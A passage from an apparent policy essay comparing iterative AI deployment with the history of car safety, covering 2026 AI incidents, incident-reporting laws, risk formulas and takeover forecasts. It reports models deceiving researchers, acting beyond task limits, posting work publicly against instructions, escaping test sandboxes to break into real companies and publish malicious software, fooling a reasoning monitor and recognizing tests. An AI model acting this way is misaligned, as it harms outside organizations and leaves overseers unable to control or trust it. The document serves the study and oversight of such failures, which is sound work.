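About 17 months later, OpenAI did block a release over a model's behavior. On September 28, 2026, it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the limits of its tasks.

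Tests can evidently catch some serious failures without any release. But when a company shelves a model, outsiders can't examine it. They can't judge how dangerous GPT-6.1 Astra was, or whether OpenAI would have been equally strict if a competitor had been about to overtake it.

Tests did not catch the problems with another OpenAI model, which the company was using internally on tasks that could last for days. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that staff had seen the model take unauthorized actions. In one case it posted its work on a public website, although it had been told to share it only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen and used the work.

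OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a task from start to finish instead of judging each action separately. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. Staff then re-ran a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later had seen no serious failure of the safeguards.

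This is a good example of the correction loop working on a small scale, where a company can watch every user closely. However, the check was weak. A model can get different results when it repeats a task, so some failures may have disappeared by chance. OpenAI also designed the new tests, judged how serious the remaining failures were and decided when to resume, and it mentions no outside reviewer in its account.

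### Break-ins that went unnoticed for months

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed a more serious failure. Several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The news prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to its paper *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

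Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems, affecting three organizations in total. The models were asked to attack fictional companies and told that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. One model took data from a real company. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed during the hour or so it was available.

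Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped its cybersecurity tests the same day. It found the three incidents on July 24 and published them on July 30, but the earliest had happened in April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything.

Before July, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). A sample can easily miss events as rare as the six break-ins in 141,006 runs. If reviewers had read a random tenth of the runs, their chance of missing all six would have been about 0.9⁶, or 53 percent.

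The July review was incomplete too. In August, while collecting records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, staff found a set of runs that the review had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those without finding another case of similar severity.

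Anthropic also changed its diagnosis. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which had apparently believed that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. In September it said that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. Its researchers had re-run parts of the records with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, behaved much the same when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had pursued its task recklessly.

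The diagnosis determines the remedy. Honda's replacement airbag inflators still contained Takata's dangerous propellant. Similarly, a company that only disconnected its tests from the internet would not correct a model's reckless behavior. Anthropic worked on both the security of its tests and the model's behavior. It added a program that blocks attempts to escape from a test, isolated its riskiest tests more securely and asked outside testers to confirm that the environment is sealed before each test.

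Finding the cause of Mythos 5's recklessness was harder. Models learn partly from rewards for completing tasks, and a badly designed task can reward cheating. In April, before it knew of any break-ins, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them as faulty. Some flawed tasks stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed automated warnings about them as false alarms. Anthropic later trained a model on 80 tasks that invited cheating, and the model attacked other systems in simulations. The experiment supports the theory that such tasks contribute to reckless behavior, but Anthropic found no single root cause.

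To see whether newer models were better, Anthropic simulated a similar situation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models correctly described the situation as a simulation before each harmful action. The company also tested its new monitors on the records of the original incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen worked reliably, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing was real.

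### Who outside the company can check

Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to records from other periods and to employees who could share confidential information. This was a much stronger outside check than OpenAI described for its internal model. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found an incident independently. On August 4, it reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access.

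Outside checks depend on the company's consent, except when a government does its own testing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR. They saw only Anthropic's report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it removed nothing.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covered the pace of research and not the break-ins, drew on much more inside information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning. NHTSA, by contrast, can demand a carmaker's records without the company's consent.

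### What the law requires companies to report

The public knows about most of these cases because a company chose to disclose them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, June 2025) recommended a system for reporting harm from AI after its release, and California passed a law that September. The table compares that law with the rules in the European Union and New York.

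| Law | What companies must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | Originally August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" involving the most advanced models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
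| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | January 2027 |

Article 73 covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those employers use to select job applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, in some cases until August 2028. Under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". Illinois has also passed a law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

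California's law is in force, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and tampering with a model or losing control of it if this kills or injures someone. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

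California's SB 53 did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said this was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic's four incidents also seem to fall outside the law, since they happened during tests and there is no sign that anyone was physically hurt. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but that August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

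The public can't yet see whether companies have reported anything under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's emergency services office doesn't have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 2027.

Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether companies are complying. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its Astra models without publishing the risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this accusation because SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. Outsiders would find it much harder to notice a missing incident report, since they can't see the ones that companies do file.

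### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate for AI

Public databases record far more incidents than these laws are likely to, but they can't show whether AI is becoming safer, partly because they define incidents differently. Sidhu and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, counts only events that led to harm. A driverless taxi that enters a closed construction zone and hits nothing could count as an incident in the first collection but not the second. Industries such as aviation study near misses systematically, but AI has no widely used system for collecting them.

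Researchers also disagree about what counts as a single incident. Anthropic counted four attacks on the same company as one. By similar reasoning, the flattering version of GPT-4o would also count as one, although hundreds of millions of people may have used it.

Even with agreed definitions, counts from news reports can be misleading. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared the AI Incident Database's records on self-driving cars with California's, because the state requires companies testing these cars to report every collision and the miles they drive. Over 85 months, the database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised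 it to 0.199 at most, which could still be due to chance.

Abraham and colleagues then used each set of figures to classify every month, for example as a period of rapid growth or one of controlled danger. The two classifications agreed in 15.3 percent of months, compared with the 9.7 percent expected by chance. Some disagreement is natural, since journalists ignore minor bumps that companies must report to the state. But a regulator who had only the database would have learned almost nothing about when collisions were rising or falling.

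Between December 2020 and November 2024, the monthly number of incidents was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. Checking for that decline required mileage data as well as incident counts.

Other kinds of AI have no equivalent of California's mileage reports. When Abraham and colleagues studied 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), they had to improvise a measure of exposure by counting how many people had bookmarked eight popular deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The raw number of incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for bookmarks and media attention, they dated the lasting increase to March 2022. The adjusted figure is still not a true rate, because bookmarks measure interest in a program rather than how many fakes people make with it.

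Demand for such figures is strong enough that weak evidence gets reported as news. Abraham and colleagues recall that the AI Incident Database's blog described deepfake fraud as "a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported this as a study's finding.

Developers have much of the missing information. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists figures that governments could request, including total use and its breakdown by industry, region and purpose. It warns that companies may consider some of this commercially sensitive.

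In July, Anthropic disclosed six break-ins in 141,006 runs, or about 4 per 100,000. Four of the six happened in the same exercise, so this average is a poor guide to the risk in any particular test. But researchers can use it as a baseline for comparing later models. They have no such baseline for the harm that chatbots do in ordinary conversations.

### Lawsuits after deaths

Families who believe that a chatbot contributed to a death can sue without waiting for a regulator to act. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the service had drawn him into a harmful emotional relationship with a chatbot. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time. Other families later sued too. In November 2025, 21 months after the boy's death, the company stopped allowing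 users under 18 to have open-ended conversations with its characters. The lawsuits were probably not the only reason, because federal regulators had also begun to investigate companion chatbots.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's case go ahead, including the claim that the app was a defective product. An appeals court took a similar step for cars in 1968, when it ruled that carmakers had to take reasonable care to limit injuries in crashes. But in January 2026 Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several others. No jury decided whether the design was defective, so the case gave other developers little guidance on what counts as a safe design.

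Lawsuits can also draw attention to faults that a rollback leaves in place. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April sued OpenAI over his conversations with GPT-4o. He died two weeks before the flattering update, so their complaint concerns earlier versions of the model, like the one OpenAI restored. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. When the family sued, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls the following month. Its July 2026 account of the internal model described a related weakness, in which models retained instructions less reliably as tasks grew longer.

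A lawsuit puts less pressure on a company that has run out of money. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against the company, and people with claims have to share what is left with its other creditors. If the business is sold, the buyer may not be liable for harm its products have already done. GM sold its main business to a new company in its 2009 bankruptcy, and in 2015 a judge ruled that the sale protected the new company from many claims over the ignition switch. An appeals court reversed much of that ruling a year later, because the old company had never told the cars' owners about the defect.

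## When repeated fixing makes a technology safe

Repeated fixing makes a technology safer only if each round of fixes removes more danger than the next release adds. Even then, the risk may stop falling while it is still too high, and a single disaster along the way could outweigh all the progress. A simple formula makes these conditions precise, but its numbers are invented for illustration because nobody has measured the real values for cars or AI.

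### The balance between fixes and new dangers

Let *r* be the risk per use, for example serious failures per million uses. In each cycle, developers remove a share *f* of the existing risk and then release a new version that adds new risk *n*:

next *r* = (1 − *f*)*r* + *n*

Suppose the risk *r* starts at 100, each round of fixes removes a fifth of it (*f* = 0.2), and each release adds 2 (*n* = 2).

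1. After one cycle, the risk is 80 + 2 = 82.
2. After two cycles, it is 65.6 + 2 = 67.6.
3. After ten cycles, it is 19.7.
4. It eventually settles at 10, where each round of fixes removes 2 and each release adds 2.

In general, the risk settles at *n*/*f*. If each release added 10 instead of 2, the same effort would reduce the risk only to 50. The risk reaches zero only if new releases add none.

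Risk falls fastest at the beginning, when there is the most danger to remove, so early gains are a poor guide to where it will settle. A product can also start below *n*/*f* and become more dangerous. With the original numbers, a risk that started at 5 would rise towards 10. This may be true of AI if early models did little harm mainly because they couldn't do much.

*No silver bullet*, a history of fire safety from The Roots of Progress, describes how electricity initially increased the danger of fire. Electric light and heat eventually replaced the open flames that had burned down many cities, but the wiring and fittings in early installations were shoddy. Fire insurers responded by founding Underwriters Laboratories to test and certify electrical products, which reduced the risk that each new product added.

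New cars brought new dangers too, such as airbags that killed children and tall SUVs that are deadlier to pedestrians. The American death rate per mile was about the same in 2025 as in 2014, which could mean that new dangers offset the fixes. But drivers' behavior also affects that rate, and Kahane's index of the risk from the vehicle itself was still falling in 2012, its last year.

By the same formula, the small steps OpenAI argues for make a product safer only if developers finish learning from one before they take the next. Suppose a developer replaces one large release that adds 2 with ten small ones that add 0.2 each. If every small release still gets a full round of fixing, with *f* = 0.2, the risk settles at 1 instead of 10. But it takes time to notice failures and fix them. If the developer squeezes all ten releases into the same period and can do only a tenth as much fixing between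 them, *f* drops to 0.02 and the risk settles at 10 again.

### What a late remedy costs

The harm from a delay depends on how many people use the product in the meantime:

extra harm = uses per month × months of delay × risk the remedy would remove

If people use a product 50 million times a month and a fix would prevent 20 failures per million uses, delaying the fix by six months results in 50 × 6 × 20 = 6,000 preventable failures, compared with about 33 for a one-day delay.

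AI developers can often release a fix in days, but their products can have far more users than any car, so even a fast fix can come after a great deal of exposure. The flattering version of GPT-4o was in use for about five days. If half of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users encountered it on one day each, that makes 250 million days of use, about the same as nearly 70,000 faulty cars driven every day for ten years. However, a flattering answer is usually much less dangerous than a faulty ignition switch.

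The delay also includes the time between the flaw reaching users and somebody noticing it. Developers who can change a model overnight save little time if they take months to discover the flaw.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula so far applies only if people can always learn from a failure and try again. If the chance of irreversible harm in each cycle is *q*, the chance of avoiding it for *N* cycles is (1 − *q*)^*N*.

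If *q* is 1 percent, the chance of getting through 50 cycles without a disaster is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5 percent. It falls to 37 percent for 100 cycles and 5 percent for 300. At any constant risk above zero, disaster becomes almost certain if the releases go on long enough.

The result depends heavily on whether *q* falls or rises as the technology becomes more capable. If *q* starts at 1 percent and falls by a twentieth of its value every cycle, the chance of getting through 50 cycles is 83 percent, and never falls below about 82 percent however many cycles follow. If *q* instead grows by a twentieth of its value every cycle, it reaches almost 11 percent by the fiftieth, and the chance of getting through all 50 is only about 12 percent. Developers therefore have to keep reducing *q* to be safe in the long run, even if it starts out small.

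The ordinary failure rate is little help in estimating *q*, and the two can move in opposite directions. A more capable model may make fewer mistakes but more serious ones. A record without disasters doesn't prove much either, because even with a 1 percent chance of disaster per release, most developers would get through 50 releases without one. Under the same rule of three that applies to self-driving cars, a developer would need about 300 releases without a disaster to show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 1 percent.

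Cars never posed this problem. Road deaths were permanent for the victims and their families, but no crash could stop the country from correcting its cars afterwards. Even the defect in tens of millions of Takata airbags killed people in separate crashes. Cities could also recover from fires. Boston burned in 1711, 1760, 1787 and 1872, and its people rebuilt it each time. Max Tegmark's objection that some technologies don't allow a second try is a claim about *q*, and the history of cars can't be used to answer it.

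### How AI differs from cars

Several differences favor AI, and others make it harder to correct.

| | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a remedy | About 20 years for a newly required feature to reach 95 percent of vehicles | Hours or days, if the developer runs the model on its own servers |
| Undoing a bad change | Owners have to bring in their cars, and about a quarter don't | The developer can restore the earlier version |
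| Records of failures | Mostly crashes and complaints | Logs of what the model did, including near misses |
| Time between new versions | Usually years | Often weeks or months |
| Spread of a new flaw | Gradual, as people buy the model | Almost immediate, to every user |
| Behavior in tests | Usually the same as on the road | May change if the model recognizes the test |

Good logs should let AI developers remove a larger share of the risk with each round of fixes than carmakers could. After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of records for similar cases, while NHTSA had to infer what happened in a crash from the wreck and a police report. Rolling back to an earlier version also helps, if that version doesn't have the same flaw.

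These advantages mostly disappear once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then keep a copy and retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall that copy. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that a developer can release a closed model, whose weights stay private, more boldly because it has much better options if something goes wrong. Theft could turn a closed model into an open one, however, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, doubts that leading developers' security is strong enough to prevent it.

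Some harm from AI is also hard to trace to any single failure. The legal scholar Noam Kolt worries about systems that gradually distort public information or people's values. Developers bear little of this harm, so they have little reason to prevent it. Market pressure similarly did little to reduce a danger from SUVs that fell mostly on people who hadn't bought them. And nobody can file a complaint about a slight change in the opinions of millions of people, so the process of fixing the problem may never start.

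Carmakers have occasionally made cars that behaved differently in tests. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, had to deliberately program diesel cars to recognize emissions tests, whereas an AI model can learn to recognize a test without anyone intending it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that "AI systems, when tested, can become aware that they are being tested", and reports him adding that they already adjust their behavior to what they think the evaluator wants to see.

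Repeated testing can make this worse even if no model tries to deceive anyone. A proposal on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog would rely on different checks and repeated attempts to correct a model, rather than a principled proof that it is safe. The proposal warns that reusing the same tests many times will tend to select models that pass them without being safe.

A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a test catches 90 percent of models with a hidden flaw and passes every sound one. If half of a developer's attempts are flawed, about 9 percent of the models that pass will be flawed. But suppose sound models are hard to make and 90 percent of attempts are flawed. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will then release a flawed one about 47 percent of the time, while believing it is removing far more risk than it is.

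The Anthropic proposal is to use about half a dozen checks, so that no model of the kind it covers could defeat them all at once. The author expects this to work but can't guarantee it.

### Will the dangers stay small enough to fix?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, whose effects will spread over decades. Organizations are slow to change how they work and to trust a new system with important tasks. On this view, a system that misbehaves will usually do so on minor tasks first, and people will correct it before they give it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable, but they don't think it has to become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Their main disagreement with the pessimists is therefore about *q*.

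After AI agents broke into real companies' systems, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revisited this view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They argue that the break-ins support their belief in gradual change, because the agents' behavior became widely known while the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

Kapoor and Narayanan also conceded that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, had paid too little attention to dangers that arise before release, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as cybersecurity. In terms of the formula, developers were removing less risk than Kapoor and Narayanan had assumed, and new models were adding more. They now think that agents may soon make widespread hacking possible and that this calls for urgent action.

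The break-ins are better evidence for their view of how severe the failures are than for their view of how soon people will notice them. One of Anthropic's incidents went undiscovered for about seven months. If clumsy agents can go unnoticed for that long, more skillful ones might escape notice for longer.

The Roots of Progress gives a different reason for optimism. Its history of fire safety attributes the progress to many improvements rather than a single invention: better pumps and hydrants, professional fire departments, automatic alarms and sprinklers, fireproof materials, building codes, and exit doors that opened outwards. Roads also became safer through a combination of equipment, road design, driver training, and campaigns against drunk driving. The essay criticizes AI safety researchers who reject every measure that wouldn't hold against the most powerful AI imaginable, and recommends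 adopting anything that adds some protection.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a blog essay, also predicts that safety will come from many layers of protection before and after release. It argues that AI is unlikely to one day become able to do expert AI research and then solve the safety problem before powerful agents are widely used, because AI's research ability and the use of agents will probably grow gradually and over the same period.

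These arguments mainly concern *f*, the share of risk that each round of fixing removes. Modest measures can add up if they work independently. Five layers that each stop 10 percent of failures would together stop 41 percent. But the layers may not be independent. A sprinkler still works if the alarm fails, whereas a model that can recognize when people are watching it might get past several safeguards in the same way. The Roots of Progress also concedes that hidden weaknesses may show up only in a disaster, and that some disasters could be too large to learn from.

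### Rare disasters and sudden changes

Kolt concentrates on such disasters. He compares them to "black swans", Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict but seem easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. A new model's abilities can surprise even its developers. Kolt cites a model that failed at a set of logic and math problems but got nearly all of them right after longer training. Developers know only about the abilities they test for, so others, including dangerous ones, may go unnoticed.

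Kolt considers the average risk that a release adds less important than the small chance that it adds an enormous amount. If one product reliably kills 10 people a year and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000, the expected number of deaths is the same. But the second product has a 95 percent chance of killing nobody over 50 years and seeming safe. Regulators who waited for evidence of harm would probably act only on the first.

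Kolt wants regulators to give worst cases more weight when they compare the costs and benefits of a rule. He also wants them to try several regulatory strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, test new ones continually, and choose ones that can expand as AI spreads. But people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any technology, so giving worst cases extra weight without estimating how likely each one is could justify blocking nearly anything. Kolt's advice is most useful where there is already evidence for part of the danger, as there now is for AI and hacking.

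Mowshowitz's objection is that the amount of fixing may not stay constant. He thinks OpenAI makes three doubtful assumptions:

1. AI will remain a tool that people direct. Mowshowitz expects competition to push companies to give AI more independence, because a person who has to approve everything slows the work down.
2. People will still earn money, own property and hold political power much as they do now.
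3. AI will improve without sudden changes in what safety measures can handle.

The third matters most for repeated fixing. Mowshowitz worries that existing precautions could stop working once AI reaches some level of ability, and that the same abilities would make their failure more dangerous. He doesn't expect AI to become all-powerful overnight. If precautions failed this way, lessons from earlier models would become less useful just as developers needed them more. In the formula, *f* would fall as *q* rose.

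evhub (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for Anthropic's staff, combines a high opinion of current models with a similar worry about later ones. The author considers most language models of the time pretty well aligned, meaning that they mostly do what people intend, but remains very worried about future systems. If that is right, a good record with present models is weak evidence about their successors.

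OpenAI hopes instead for safety methods that work better as models become more capable. It has shown, for example, that AI-written critiques help people notice flaws in a model's work. If such methods keep improving as models do, *f* could rise with capability. The company believes that greater intelligence can help keep even superhuman AI under control, but acknowledges that nobody has proved this yet.

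Mowshowitz nevertheless supported releasing AI in steps at the time, provided developers took proper precautions and used what they learned partly to "figure out when to stop". One possible rule, based on the formula, is to pause when *n* is greater than *f* × *r*, because risk rises whenever a release adds more than the last round of fixes removed. But that rule covers only ordinary failures. Developers would have to judge the chance of an irreversible failure from warning signs, and act on them before any serious harm occurred. Mowshowitz points out that if a danger is growing exponentially, a response that waits for clear damage will come too late. For example, if the danger doubles with every release and organizing a response takes five releases, the danger will be 32 times as large by then.

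### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Christiano gave three public lectures in Toronto. He began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). By a takeover he meant that AI systems would pursue their own goals and control what happens on Earth, and even the US president could not stop them. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if developers continue as fast as possible.

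His reasoning starts with the automation of AI research. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, sets out the steps:

1. AI systems become good enough to do all the research needed to improve AI. This could take from several months to several years.
2. Better AI then means more and better researchers, who improve it further. If this feedback outweighs diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine years or so.
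3. Meanwhile, developers train agents to earn as much reward as they can. This may teach some of them to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done.
4. Faster progress makes it harder to correct these tendencies and makes failure more serious. If developers built superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) without better methods, he expects that humanity would permanently lose control of it.

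Christiano's claim covers almost every quantity in the formula. New risk would arrive faster, developers would have less time to remove it, and the chance of irreversible harm would grow. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said that current work on better grading and on stopping models from gaming their rewards should help for the next few model generations. But he thought that no current approach had a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence. He also doubted that companies' risk assessments were good enough for them to notice problems in time.

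None of this requires a company to release anything. The most dangerous system could be one that a developer uses internally to do research. Car history has no equivalent, since a car that never left the factory endangered hardly anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that there are dangers before release, which brings them closer to Christiano on this point, although they still disagree with him about how large those dangers are. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants developers to stop working on better algorithms "right now", which goes well beyond slowing releases.

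In September, Christiano estimated a 4 percent risk over the next year and 15 percent over three years, though he described these figures as subjective beliefs that were neither precise nor stable. They imply a risk of about 6 percent in each of the second and third years, so he expected the yearly danger to grow. By mid-November, his estimate for the next year was about 10 percent. If new models came out monthly and the risk were spread evenly among them, that would be about 0.9 percent per release, close to the 1 percent in the earlier example, but Christiano did not tie the risk to releases.

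Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates as a basis for policy because there is no record of similar events to derive them from. This is a good reason to distrust the difference between 4 and 10 percent, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger. A constant risk of 1 percent a year, a tenth of Christiano's November estimate, would still add up to a 39.5 percent chance of takeover over 50 years. So the most important question is whether the annual risk will fall as people gain experience.

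The evidence doesn't settle that question. Recent break-ins support Christiano's claim that training can produce agents that pursue a goal past the limits people set, but they don't show that such agents would try to take control of the world or that they could. He also calls the evidence about a research feedback loop very uncertain. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, are even more pessimistic. They think that building AI smarter than people this decade would lead to an unprecedented catastrophe (*The Problem*, 2024). If they are right, *q* would be close to 1 for that system, and having fixed all the earlier ones would make little difference.

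### Would approval before sale have served cars better?

The main alternative to releasing a product and fixing it later is to make companies prove it is safe before they sell it, as drug regulators do. *draft for comment towards a philosophy of safety*, an essay on how societies make technology safer, notes that a century ago companies sold new drugs with little or no testing, sometimes not even on animals. Today's trials delay new drugs, but the essay counts better testing as part of medical progress.

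A similar system for cars would have had plenty to test by the mid-1950s, because researchers already knew which parts of a car injured people. A regulator could have refused to approve new models that lacked the available remedies. That might have saved some of the roughly 25,900 people who died from 1960 to 1967 because cars lacked equipment as effective as that of 1978. A regulator with test results like those of GM and Ford in 1969 could also have required airbags that were less dangerous to children before carmakers sold millions of them.

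Approval would have done much less good in the early 1900s. Before Hugh DeHaven's crash research in the 1940s, regulators would hardly have known what to require. They might well have focused on speed, as the red flag laws did, and kept people from benefiting from cars without anyone learning how to make crashes survivable.

Strict approval could also have delayed safety equipment. American courts struck down some rules because NHTSA had not shown that the required equipment worked in real use. A cautious regulator might have demanded the same evidence from carmakers before approving a new device, although that evidence is hard to collect before the device is on sale. Putting stability control in all of one year's new vehicles saves roughly 6,000 lives over those vehicles' lifetimes. Carmakers introduced it gradually, so a year's delay at the start would have led to far fewer deaths than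 that, but the number would have grown with the number of cars affected.

Some products that later proved dangerous would have passed almost any test. Takata's propellant became dangerous after years of heat and moisture, and Firestone's tires rarely failed when new, so regulators would still have needed crash data and recalls.

European governments approve new types of car before sale, while American carmakers certify their own. Europe has made faster progress on safety, but differences in seat-belt use and drunk driving explain at least part of that, so comparing the two can't show how much approval contributed.

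Approval would probably have served Americans better from the mid-1950s, if regulators had limited it to known dangers and allowed trials of new equipment on a modest number of cars. Before then, it might have done more harm than good.

The case for requiring approval before release is much stronger when the harm could be irreversible. Suppose a new technology would save 1,000 lives a month but has a 1 percent chance of killing 10 million people. Delaying its release for six months of testing would lead to 6,000 deaths. Even if the tests reduced the chance of disaster only to 0.9 percent, they would prevent 10,000 expected deaths, more than the delay would cause. Approval may work less well for AI, because a model may recognize the tests, or do its damage inside the company before anyone applies for approval.

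## Institutions that iterative AI deployment would need

Repeated fixes made cars safer because police, insurers, courts, researchers and NHTSA each handled part of the correction process, though often years late. AI developers still handle most of that process themselves. Seven institutions would cover every stage of it without leaving them all to the company whose product failed.

| Institution | Takes in | Produces | Run by |
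|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure statistics | Developers' counts of conversations, tasks and running time | Total use of each model, needed for any failure rate | A national statistics office |
| Incident and near-miss reports | Accounts from companies, employees, users and researchers | Warnings and a public record without names | A neutral agency that can't punish anyone |
| Accident investigator | Logs, interviews and access to the model | A public finding on the cause, with recommendations | An agency independent of developers and the regulator |
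| Power to correct | Investigators' findings and urgent reports | Orders to restrict, roll back or repair a model | A safety regulator |
| Safety standards | Experiments, investigations and limited trials | Binding requirements with deadlines | The same regulator |
| Staged release | A plan filed in advance and results from each stage | A decision to expand, pause or withdraw | The developer, with an outside evaluator keeping count |
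| Remedy checks | Failure rates before and after a fix | A public verdict on whether it worked | People who neither designed nor ordered the fix |

### Counting how much people use AI

Miles are an obvious measure of exposure for cars. AI has no such unit, because one request may be a spelling question and another may set an agent working for three days. Suppose an agent has 10 serious failures in a million tasks. If each task takes 50 steps and the developer counts every step as a use, the rate drops from 10 per million tasks to 0.2 per million steps, although the agent is no safer. The statistics office would therefore have to define the units itself, such as conversations for chatbots, and tasks and running hours for agents.

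Governments can ask for these figures before they have the power to demand them. Stein and colleagues cite Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives combined data from payment companies and can also compel businesses to answer its surveys under a 2017 law. Voluntary agreements are quicker to set up, but they depend on goodwill, and some companies will share much more than others.

Developers can reasonably object that usage figures would show competitors which markets they are winning. The office could publish industry totals immediately and each company's figures six months later. Some companies already follow similar rules. The EU requires online platforms to publish how many Europeans use them, and California requires companies testing self-driving cars to report their mileage.

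### Reporting near misses without fear

In the fall of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US government opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send it confidential reports, and staff remove the names and look for patterns. NASA runs it because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend their licenses. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and files a report within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, unless the case involves a crime or an accident. The system has received more than two million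 reports.

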